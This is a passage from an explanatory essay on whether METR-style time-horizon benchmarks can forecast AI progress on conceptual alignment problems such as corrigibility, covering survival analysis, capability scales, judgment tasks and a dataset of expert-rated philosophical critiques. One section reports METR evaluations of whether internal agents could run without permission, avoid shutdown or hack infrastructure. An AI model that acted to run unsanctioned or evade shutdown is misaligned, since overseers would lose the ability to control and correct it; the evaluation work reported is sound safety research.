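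Neither paper settled the question. Hudson, writing about three months after Nayebi, states that the existing literature specifies no goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem. A program that scored attempts in 2025 would have had to accept or reject each proposal, and the field had no agreed test for doing so.

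Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, explains why this is common. Scholl calls a problem benchmarkable if someone can write a precise, automatic test for a solution, which requires knowing in advance what would count as one. For many benchmarkable problems, people also know how to measure partial progress. Scholl expects such problems to be easier on average, because a solution that people can already specify tends to be closer to what they already know. Famous open problems in mathematics are exceptions, and Scholl suspects they owe much of their fame to having clear criteria. Alignment is one of Scholl's examples of a problem with neither a precise test for a solution nor a known way to measure partial progress.

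An imperfect scoring rule would not help much either. According to a list of the method's limitations by one of its main authors, which METR published in January 2026, some poorly verifiable tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. A 50% horizon is of little use for such work because people can't easily tell which half of the output is good. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken or wrongly scored, even a perfect system would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. Experts who judge definitions of corrigibility are unlikely to agree closely enough to keep errors that rare.

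### No completion time for what nobody has completed

METR calculates a task's length from the times of people who finish it. Kwa and colleagues counted 286 successes in the 558 timed attempts at the longer tasks in METR's first suite. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that 61% of attempts across HCAST succeeded, but only 110 of the 189 tasks had even one success. METR leaves out the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and acknowledges that counting them would increase the measured task lengths. ErnestScribbler estimated this increase at less than 50% for software tasks, but it can be enormous for research problems.

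Suppose ten researchers work separately on the same problem. Three solve it, after 1, 2 and 4 months, and the other seven give up after 60 months each. METR's rule uses only the successful times, whose geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 months.

Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that medical researchers use when some patients outlive the study, also counts the seven failures. Each one shows that the problem takes that researcher more than 60 months. The simplest version assumes a constant success rate, meaning that a researcher who hasn't solved the problem has the same chance of solving it in every month. The best estimate of the rate is the number of successes divided by all the months worked:

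3 / (1 + 2 + 4 + 7 × 60) = 3 / 427 per month

The average time to a solution is the inverse, 427 / 3, or about 142 months, which is 71 times METR's figure. On METR's chart, a factor of 71 is a little over six doublings, or about 22 months of progress at the current pace.

The second estimate isn't obviously right either. If each researcher needed 142 months on average, the chance that three or more of the ten would finish within four months would be about 0.2%. A more natural reading is that three of them had the right idea or training and the other seven would never have solved the problem, in which case a single task length describes neither group.

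An open problem has no successes yet. If all ten researchers had stopped after 60 months, METR's rule would have nothing to average, and the constant-rate formula would divide 600 by zero. The failures would still be some evidence. If the average time were 200 months, the chance of all ten failing would be only about 5%. The average is therefore probably longer than 200 months, but the data don't limit how much longer.

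Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* applies survival analysis to a list of conjectures from Wikipedia, including unsolved ones, that the research group AI Impacts compiled in 2014 and updated in 2020. The share still open fell almost exponentially over time, with a half-life of 117 years. This gives a rough expectation for the whole class of problems but doesn't distinguish hard conjectures from easy ones. It also measures calendar years rather than hours of work, and the list may be skewed because people may remember old conjectures mainly if they were solved or unusually hard. Even with these limits, conjectures are easier to count than definitions of corrigibility, because mathematicians knew what would settle each one.

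METR falls back on an expert's estimate for the length of 29% of the tasks in version 1.1, according to Nguyen and Fithian. For an HCAST task without a successful attempt, the expert is the task's creator or someone else familiar with it. Nobody is that familiar with the solution to corrigibility. An expert could still guess, but they would be forecasting when research will succeed, which is close to what people hoped to learn from the benchmark.

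### No list of tasks that research has yet to find

Even a good estimate of corrigibility's task length would be only one data point. A time horizon for conceptual alignment research would need a sample of the field's tasks, including problems nobody has thought of yet. A list of open problems made before 2015 might have left out corrigibility, at least in the form Soares and colleagues gave it. Noticing new problems is part of the research, so a sample drawn only from known problems would be incomplete.

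METR has a milder version of this difficulty with software. It acknowledged in its January note that the wider set of tasks its suite is drawn from "is not super well-defined", so reasonable people could extend the suite in different ways and get quite different trends. For example, METR's tasks are all self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. If an AI system had a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether it could do a three-year project alone or only with the feedback a manager normally gives. METR has no tasks with repeated human feedback, so its data don't favour either interpretation.

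The choice of tasks can also favour AI systems. METR mostly builds tasks that systems can't yet do but might manage in a year or two. Developers can train a system on anything that software can score, so METR finds it hard to make scorable tasks that don't overestimate how well systems do in real work. Scholl argues that this affects benchmarks in general, since the easiest tasks to measure are also the easiest to train on. Conceptual problems would be harder to train on, but only because they lack the automatic scores that the benchmark needs.

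### Is duration the same as difficulty?

Even if historians could supply reliable times for great discoveries, Scholl doesn't believe that hours could serve as a common unit of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but Scholl doubts that it makes sense to ask whether Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand is hard because it takes so much energy, persuading a hostile leader to end a war is hard because of the people involved, and discovering the laws of electromagnetism is hard for scientific reasons. Scholl also can't see how to describe Isaac Newton's unusual productivity as a long time horizon.

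Some of these examples don't count against METR, because its rule against lengthening a task through repetition would exclude most of the digging. The comparison with Shannon is harder to dismiss, because a person who has the right insight can finish in an afternoon while someone without it never succeeds. One reader of Scholl's essay gives the everyday example of contest mathematics, where many problems are easy for anyone who knows the right tool and very hard for everyone else. The ten hypothetical researchers would show the same split if three of them happened to know the tool.

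Another reader defends duration as a measure of search. On a long task, a person has to try approaches, learn from the results and keep the parts of the plan consistent, and the number of possible paths grows quickly with the number of steps. The time a person takes would then roughly track how much searching the task requires. Whether this holds for insights depends on how people reach them. Shannon's five years reflect something about the difficulty of information theory if he worked through many partial ideas, but they mainly reflect when the insight occurred to him if he got there mostly through one unusual way of seeing the problem.

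The time a task takes people is an uneven guide to whether AI can do it, even when software can score the task. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter when systems had to operate a computer by sight. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a system's success, although price should roughly follow an engineer's hours. METR's author can't explain the result. Nguyen and Fithian cite two more studies in which human time predicted success poorly, one on understanding videos and the other on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives the general reason that some tasks, such as simple spatial reasoning, are quick for people and hard for AI, while others would take people extremely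 long and AI very little time.

### A scale without equal units

Anyone who says that AI capability is growing exponentially needs a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but exam marks don't measure ability this way. A student with six marks out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one with four, but isn't 50% better.

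Lewis separates two steps in interpreting any such number. The first goes from the score to what the test measures, such as skill at answering mathematics questions, and the second goes from that skill to what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. A loose connection at each step is enough to tell which of two systems is better, but both connections must be almost exact to tell how much better it is.

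Lewis argues that the problem also applies to time horizons, even though two hours are twice as long as one. He puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, at 719, a difference of 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would have added more capability than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5, which he finds absurd.

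Lewis also shows that the same results form a steep exponential when plotted in hours but a much straighter line when plotted as the share of METR's tasks completed. Each doubling of the horizon goes with a gain of about six percentage points in that share. He suspects that the exponential arises because the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. If a task one step harder takes a person ten times as long, a system that advances one step a year will have a horizon that grows tenfold a year, even though its ability, counted in steps, grows steadily.

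This argument applies to software as much as to conceptual research, but it does rule out treating conceptual research as a task some fixed number of doublings beyond the current horizon. Without equal units, nobody knows how much ability the next doubling represents, let alone how many doublings separate a working week of programming from a definition of corrigibility. Lewis accepts that people can roughly order differences as well as levels. For example, most would agree that the United States and North Korea are further apart in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States, even though there is no unit of democracy.

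### Predicting without a natural quantity

A measure can be useful without corresponding to anything fundamental. Readers of Scholl's essay compared METR's trend to scaling laws, the regular relationships between the computing power used to train a language model and its error in predicting text. Lower error goes with better performance on many other tasks, though nobody derived this from first principles. Scholl grants that odd measures can predict well, as puzzles about abstract shapes do for human intelligence, but finds the evidence for horizons weaker than that for scaling laws. Ord takes the clear trend across very different tasks as a sign that METR is measuring something real.

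Temperature wasn't always a settled scale. In the comments on Lewis's post, one reader notes that thermometers based on different physical effects agree only at the points where people set them to agree, and that a degree near absolute zero is much harder to achieve than one at room temperature. Engineers manage with models that connect what they can measure to the outcomes they need, and they keep testing those models. Lewis also cites thermometry as a hopeful precedent, because physicists improved their theories and instruments together.

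This reply justifies using the trend to forecast progress in software. METR defends its work the same way in the January note, where it stands by the long-run rate of growth. But the reply doesn't establish that the trend can forecast progress in conceptual research. Forecasters could test the scaling laws because they could also measure performance on the other tasks. To test whether horizons predict progress on problems like corrigibility, they would need dated measurements of that progress, which they can't get in the usual way without a scoring rule.

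### Other estimates of difficulty

If human time is the obstacle, researchers could estimate difficulty from something else. One reader of Scholl's essay suggests rating problems and solvers as if they were chess opponents. A solver wins by solving a problem, and a problem that nobody solves keeps gaining rating points. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model already estimates each AI system's ability in a similar way. After rescaling, these estimates nearly match METR's time horizons, so plotting them instead of hours preserves most of the shape of METR's chart. *BRIDGE* (2026) infers difficulty from AI systems' performance but then uses known human times to convert it into hours for new benchmarks.

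Both methods could replace many of the expensive timed attempts, but they still need scored attempts that include both successes and failures. If every solver fails, the results barely distinguish a very hard problem from an impossible one. The same reader proposes measuring the length of the shortest hint that would let a modest reasoner solve the problem. This comes closer to Scholl's concern because it measures the missing insight rather than the hours spent without it. But only someone who knows the solution can write the hint, so the measure could be used to compare past discoveries but not to rate open problems.

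Experts can rate the difficulty of a problem that nobody has solved. A panel could rank corrigibility against other open conceptual problems by difficulty, and even say roughly which gaps between them are large, though the ranking wouldn't have equal units. The panel would still need some way to recognise a success, and people can agree that a problem is very hard while disagreeing about whether a proposed answer solves it.

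Money is the other candidate, and Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* also recommends looking at what people will pay, alongside concrete milestones. Nearly every kind of work has a price, including work that no program can score, so prices would at least put conceptual research on the same axis as software. But trends in money can still extrapolate badly. One commenter on Lewis's post notes that Anthropic's revenue, on its current trend, would match the rest of the world's output in about three years. A price also depends on how much the buyer wants the result, as well as how hard it is to produce, so a large prize for solving corrigibility would mainly show how badly the sponsor wanted an answer. The money already spent on corrigibility is at most a lower limit on the cost of solving it.

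## Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that need judgment?

Open conceptual problems have no time horizon of their own, so a forecaster who applies METR's chart to them has to assume that progress on checkable tasks carries over to work that needs judgment. Judgment tasks offer a partial test of this assumption. For example, no program can score the design of a new evaluation, but experienced people can judge whether it is good.

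AI systems that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, much as people do across different kinds of mental tests. Nguyen and Fithian could model METR's data with a single ability value for each system, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into one scale on the same principle. If one general ability drives most scores, whatever makes a system better at long programming projects should also help it criticise an argument. But the correlation is weaker evidence for carry-over than it looks, because newer systems are better at almost everything. Scores on any two benchmarks would therefore rise together over the years even if developers trained each skill separately.

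The argument that gains don't carry over rests on how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a problem many times, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. This takes a huge number of scores, which are easy to get when software can check the answer. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that the method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. The research group Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on another measure, WeirdML V2, but had too little early data to be sure. WeirdML consists of machine-learning problems that software can score, so automatic scoring may not be enough for fast progress if developers don't train on that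 kind of task.

Chess shows that gains on one task can fail to carry over to others. Another Epoch AI article cites a rough calculation that, on a chart like METR's but based on chess, computers of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days, even though they could do almost nothing else. Today's language models are far more general, so the chess example doesn't show that their gains will fail to carry over.

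The two arguments lead to different forecasts. If the horizon on judgment tasks is shorter but grows at the same rate, it trails the horizon on checkable tasks by a fixed delay. If it grows more slowly, the delay increases and the checkable trend becomes a worse guide every year. Suppose a system has a horizon of 32 hours on checkable tasks and, if anyone could measure it, one hour on judgment tasks, a gap of five doublings. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, judgment will always be 18 months behind, and after 18 months the two horizons will be 1,024 hours and 32 hours. If the judgment horizon doubles only half as often, it will have reached less than six hours by then.

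### Messier tasks in METR's first suite

In a 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the difference. They listed 16 properties that tend to make real work harder for AI systems than benchmark tasks of the same length. Epoch AI gives "Not purely automatic scoring" and "Dynamic environment" as examples. A task's messiness score was the number of these properties it had.

The longer tasks, from HCAST and RE-Bench, had a mean messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks than their length would predict, by about eight percentage points for each extra point of messiness. But success rates rose at a similar pace on the more and less messy tasks.

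Within this range, systems performed worse on messier tasks but did not improve noticeably more slowly on them. This is some of the best evidence that the rates of improvement are equal, because the same systems attempted both groups of tasks under the same conditions. But the range is limited. Even the messiest tasks had a fixed statement and a way to score the result, and the study has no data on anything as messy as a research paper.

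### Nine benchmarks in other domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared trends on nine existing benchmarks. METR used published scores and whatever information it could find about how long the questions take people, and ran almost no new experiments. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed that success falls with task length at the same rate as in its own suite, and found the time horizon that would produce that score.

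| Domain | Horizon of the best systems in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and programming | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon, because length barely predicted success | None |

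Computer use, for example, has a shorter time horizon that grows at a similar rate. A horizon 50 times shorter is about 5.6 doublings behind, or 22 months at four months per doubling, which matches METR's remark that computer use was about two years behind. The horizon for self-driving grows more slowly. Over five years, a 20-month doubling time gives three doublings, compared with 15 for a four-month doubling time. METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential.

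The study therefore shows that both patterns occur, but not which one applies to tasks that need judgment. Apart from self-driving, all of its evidence comes from benchmarks, which METR expects to be easier than real work in the same field. METR didn't know how large that gap was or "whether it's a constant-factor or rate difference". People who build benchmarks may also favour fields where progress is about to happen, which would make AI progress look faster overall than it is. Two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, management and nursing, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out.

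The figures are also noisy. METR had no human times for one mathematics contest, so it assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. It did adjust some task lengths for human failures, which it doesn't do in its main method. People succeeded on 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of operating desktop programs, so METR divided the task times by 0.72.

METR's later work widened the range of time horizons further. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Success at making coffee is easy to check, so a short horizon doesn't prove that a task needs judgment.

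### The same code, scored by tests and by people

Comparing domains changes both the tasks and the scoring. In another 2025 study, METR kept the tasks the same and scored the code in two ways. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers then judged whether the maintainers could accept the code as it stood, and found none that was acceptable. Typical faults were missing tests, poor documentation and low code quality. Even code that passed the tests needed 20 to 30 minutes of repairs on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have needed for the whole task.

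This is direct evidence that an automatic score can overstate how much usable work a system produces. It is less clear that the missing part was judgment, because software can check formatting, and developers can train a system to write tests and documentation. The study also covered only one system, so we can't tell from it whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

### METR's judgment results in 2026

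METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission and avoid being shut down. The answer depended partly on the agents' capabilities, and the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings. When progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting an existing program or finding security flaws, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, they had to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. The agents were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what an adversary would do.

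METR based this finding on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. This breadth makes the finding more credible than a result on a single benchmark. But METR gives only an overall assessment, without a number for the size of the gap, and it groups judgment with stealth, which developers have good reasons not to train.

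In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The system completed some that METR had never seen a public model solve. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Wen and colleagues had made these kinds of decisions for their agents before the agents started work on the weak-to-strong problem.

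METR (2026) made the same distinction in the next evaluations. It judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, but limited this claim to verifiable tasks. It based this judgment mainly on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

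In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported on tasks that METR had chosen because they need judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a dataset of this kind, by Cooper and colleagues, as one of the five tasks in its September test of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR 2026).

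Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the evaluation designs useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These can both be true if the bar is lower than usefulness. For example, a design could be competent but measure something that METR already measures better. The employees' verdict may also be based mostly on designs from older models. On either reading, the designs improved within a year, but Newsroom America doesn't say where the bar was, so it's unclear whether the best current designs are useful.

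The ratings can't be converted into a doubling time, because "clearly below" and "borderline above" are two points on a verbal scale without units. The ratings also depend on what one organisation's staff look for in an evaluation. Matt Putz, a contributor to the METR report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Two companies have published data on ordinary research work, which mixes checkable tasks with ones that need judgment. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

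A second post in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined where agents' performance remained uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The 46% figure is compatible with the September description, because an agent that can do some three-day tasks may still fail at half of the three-hour ones.

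Checkability alone doesn't explain these results. Software can test whether inference code is correct and fast, while checking a training run can involve interpreting ambiguous signs of trouble. If only checkability mattered, the agents should have done better at the coding. Other factors, such as codebase size or task length, probably matter too.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's internal results with what the benchmarks would predict. Google's results come from material it published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. Naam used ECI scores to estimate the horizon each company's model would have on METR's chart. At 80% success, the estimate for OpenAI's model was 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal results, and the estimate for Google's model was 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. The corresponding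 ratios for *AI 2027*, an influential forecast of rapid AI progress, were 111 and 114.

Naam also compared the internal horizons with an estimate for the best model available on 1 September. That estimate, 26.7 hours, was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. If Naam used the same internal figures throughout, the matched models would have benchmark horizons of a little over six hours. About a factor of four in the larger ratios therefore comes from comparing the internal data with a stronger model, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer.

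### Does the comparison count the same thing?

The two sides of Naam's comparison involve different tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, while employees assign whatever work they have, and much of the context may be in their heads. Epoch AI gives the example of email. An AI system can write an email quickly and well, but it may not know the sender's schedule or what two people agreed in conversation. Better judgment might not help an agent that fails because it lacks this kind of information.

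METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times longer than its own staff on some software repairs. If OpenAI counts the time its own researchers would need, it would rate the same job as much shorter. Correcting for a factor of that size would reduce the ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7. The correction is uncertain because METR measured the factor on only a few tasks, and OpenAI's work may need less inside knowledge than those repairs did.

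The two sides of the comparison also define success differently. METR uses a program to mark each attempt as a pass or a fail. In OpenAI's data, according to Udinmwen, the agent has to complete the task without human help. That standard is presumably closer to what METR's reviewers demanded of the open-source code. The benchmark horizon is also an estimate from ECI scores, not a result from running these models on METR's tasks, and Naam's critics questioned whether ECI was the right measure.

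Naam also discusses the objection that some assigned tasks may be impossible. An employee might ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or to use data it can't access. Even a small share of such tasks would distort an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a system must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. With the typical slope of METR's curve (β = 0.6), this makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter, while the 50% horizon shrinks by only a third. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no system could have an 80% horizon.

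If OpenAI's published 80% horizon of 12 minutes and its 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours describe the same work, success falls more slowly with task length than it does on METR's tasks (β is about 0.4). The 50% horizon would then be a little over two hours, about 11 times the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times on METR's suite. At 50% success, the benchmark estimate would be about 15 times the internal horizon, roughly half the ratio at 80%. Agents inside OpenAI seem to fail at a fair number of short tasks, which could reflect impossible requests, missing context or real unreliability.

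A ratio of 33 also doesn't mean that the agents are 33 times less capable. If OpenAI's tasks resemble METR's, a horizon of 12 minutes falls in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small change in ability produces a large change in the horizon.

These corrections overlap, so multiplying them together would be wrong, and the published figures don't show how much of the gap would remain after them. Naam is still right that an employee who hands an agent ordinary research work shouldn't expect the reliability that a benchmark horizon implies. But the ratios of 33 and 41 combine differences in tasks, human times, success criteria and models, so they don't measure how much worse AI systems are at judgment.

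### A lower level or a slower rate?

The evidence shows that models perform worse on tasks that need judgment than on checkable tasks, but it doesn't establish that they improve more slowly on them. METR found weaker performance on messier tasks in 2025, and again on open-ended and judgment tasks throughout 2026, with different models and different people assessing the work. Each result has other possible explanations, but all of them would have to be misleading in the same direction for models to be equally good at both kinds of task.

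There is less evidence on rates of improvement, and most of it comes from tasks that software can score. AI systems improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones, and about as fast on computer use as on programming, but much more slowly on self-driving. Epoch AI suspects that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify, but its data don't test this directly.

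The most direct evidence for a slower rate is Naam's report that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Slower growth matters more for forecasts than the ratio of 33, which would amount to a delay of only about 18 months if the growth rates were equal. Some objections to the ratio also don't apply to the growth rate, because a constant share of impossible tasks, or a constant difference between newcomers and staff, shortens every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged.

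However, a change in the tasks could hide real progress. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex work. If employees give a better agent harder tasks of the same length, its measured horizon can stay the same even though the agent has improved. Four months is also a short time. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon should have grown by a factor of about 2.2, and METR considers that the choice of tasks alone can often change a horizon by a factor of two. ErnestScribbler found METR's doubling time robust to errors in the human completion times, but that result depends on many systems attempting a common set of tasks over several years. Internal data would need to cover comparable work for a similarly long period to show that the rate is slower.

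## How well do models judge conceptual arguments?

Cooper and colleagues, at the AI safety group Redwood Research and at Anthropic, built a common set of judgment tasks for conceptual reasoning and ran it on models from GPT-4 to those available in August 2026.

Nobody has an answer key for conceptual questions, so Cooper and colleagues ask models to judge arguments instead of conclusions. Few large philosophical debates have been settled, but both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and philosophy textbooks mainly teach arguments. Raters also agree more easily when they see an argument in context, for example when someone raises an objection about infinite happiness against a utilitarian who has restricted the theory to finite cases.

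The approach also assumes that judging arguments well helps people reach better conclusions. In support, Cooper and colleagues observe that people construct and weigh arguments to reach their philosophical views. This is weak evidence, since people have argued about free will for centuries without agreeing, but the alternative is to settle such questions without weighing arguments.

### Positions, critiques and ratings

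The main dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), contains 560 positions and 1,461 critiques. A position is a text that makes a claim, usually with an argument for it, and a critique tries to refute it. The subjects include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind and politics. In the 2025 version, the largest group of positions came from books, and others from magazines, blogs, online forums and students' philosophy coursework. Models wrote about half of that version's 951 critiques. The researchers chose many of these because the best model judges disagreed about them, which makes the dataset harder.

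Human experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the attacked claims were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument |
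| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Centrality and strength have numerical meanings. Suppose a position claims that Z is 75% likely, because X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and either would lead to Z. Refuting X would lower the probability of Z to 50%, a third less, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about one third. If the critique makes X half as likely, its strength is 0.5. The product, one sixth, is the proportion by which the critique should lower a reader's confidence in Z. Raters often disagree about how to divide the credit between centrality and strength, so Cooper and colleagues use only the product to score models.

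Other rules keep weak critiques from scoring well. An appeal to authority has no strength, so "most philosophers reject dualism" scores zero as an objection to dualism. A critique that says only that a policy might have downsides also scores about zero, because anyone proposing the policy would already know that. When a position is ambiguous, the rater gives most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

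Rating a short item takes about 5 to 15 minutes. Emery Cooper, a researcher at Redwood, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and her colleague Caspar Oesterheld rated those 16. The dataset has 2,140 ratings, according to Epoch AI, so at most 679 critiques were rated by a second person, and more than half depend on one person's judgment.

When two raters differ widely, they discuss the item. Either can add a new rating if the other noticed something they missed, and the dataset keeps the original rating. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest model judges. This catches slips, but not errors she shares with the models.

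Writing style can also indicate a critique's quality. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could therefore score well by recognising who wrote a critique, without following its argument. Human raters don't see who wrote a critique, but they can often guess when a model did.

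### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One published item concerns the is-ought gap, the doctrine that purely factual statements never imply what anyone ought to do. The position is that a three-line argument bridges the gap: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The conclusion follows, and both premises seem factual, since the first is about what a person believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

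The first critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks that nobody has moral obligations could accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. Three experts gave the critique the highest rating for centrality, because it attacks the claim on which the argument depends, but they gave it overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05.

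According to another critique, the "ought" is in the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, although it doesn't look like one. The experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00.

Claude Opus 4 gave the first, mistaken critique an overall rating of 0.9. In its written reasoning, the model correctly stated that the premise describes a belief, but then treated the "ought" inside that belief as if the premise itself were a moral claim. It also called the alleged error a well-known fallacy and praised the critique as insightful. This was one of the model's largest mistakes on the dataset. Cooper and colleagues consider it fairly typical of how models fail, by reaching a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing the model a few rated examples first prevents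 some of these failures.

The size of the penalty depends on the measure. One measure from 2025 averages the differences between the model's and an expert's ratings across the dimensions, with half the weight on the overall rating. By this measure, Opus 4's error on the first critique was 0.73 when compared with Cooper's ratings, three times its average error. The other measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, uses only the order in which a model ranks critiques of the same position. If Opus 4 had rated the better critique 0.95, it would have ranked the two correctly and received no penalty for rating the worse one 0.9. If it had rated the better critique 0.85, the penalty would have been 1.00, the full difference between Cooper's ratings.

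Even on this clear-cut item, the experts' ratings are philosophical judgments. A defender of the argument could reply that the second premise is a factual generalisation about beliefs, which has moral consequences only when combined with the first. The raters agreed that this reply fails, or at least doesn't save the position, but there is no proof that they are right.

### How the ceiling was estimated

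According to Epoch AI, LMCA's current score is the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise together in a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Even a perfect judge would not score 100, because human ratings contain errors. Cooper and colleagues estimate the ceiling at roughly 85, based on how well the experts agree with one another.

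The most careful test of that agreement used 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated every critique and two more rated some, without seeing one another's ratings. The group then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings. Raters were supposed to change a rating only because of an argument, not because they were outnumbered.

On the measure that averages differences across dimensions, the raters' first ratings were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the group's final average, while GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.169 away. The raters' figures somewhat understate their error, because each rater's own final rating was part of that average. Cooper and colleagues then treated the final average as the truth and calculated the error a perfect judge would have if scored against Cooper's ratings alone. It was 0.126 against her first ratings and 0.079 against those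 she had double-checked, so her rechecking removed more than a third of the apparent error.

The discussion brought most of the large disagreements down to 0.3 or less. The experts came to agree closely on the strength of one critique even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it, which supports the idea behind the dataset. Three large disagreements remained. One concerned the claim that poverty doesn't reduce freedom, because only active interference by other people can. According to the critique, it is odd to say that a person whose government removed their legs at birth is unfree to walk, but a person born without legs is not. The experts' overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on how compelling they found this comparison.

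A human expert may score well below the ceiling of 85. If rating errors are random and independent, a correlation of 0.85 between true quality and the ratings means that true quality accounts for about 72% of the variation (0.85 squared), so two equally accurate experts would correlate with each other at about 0.72. On that simple model, a model scoring in the high seventies would match the ratings better than a second expert would.

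Errors the raters share are more troublesome, because they increase agreement without increasing accuracy. The raters belong to a small group of researchers with overlapping interests, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. If the raters all share a mistaken assumption about decision theory, for example, a model will lose points for avoiding it.

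### Consistency and decision theory

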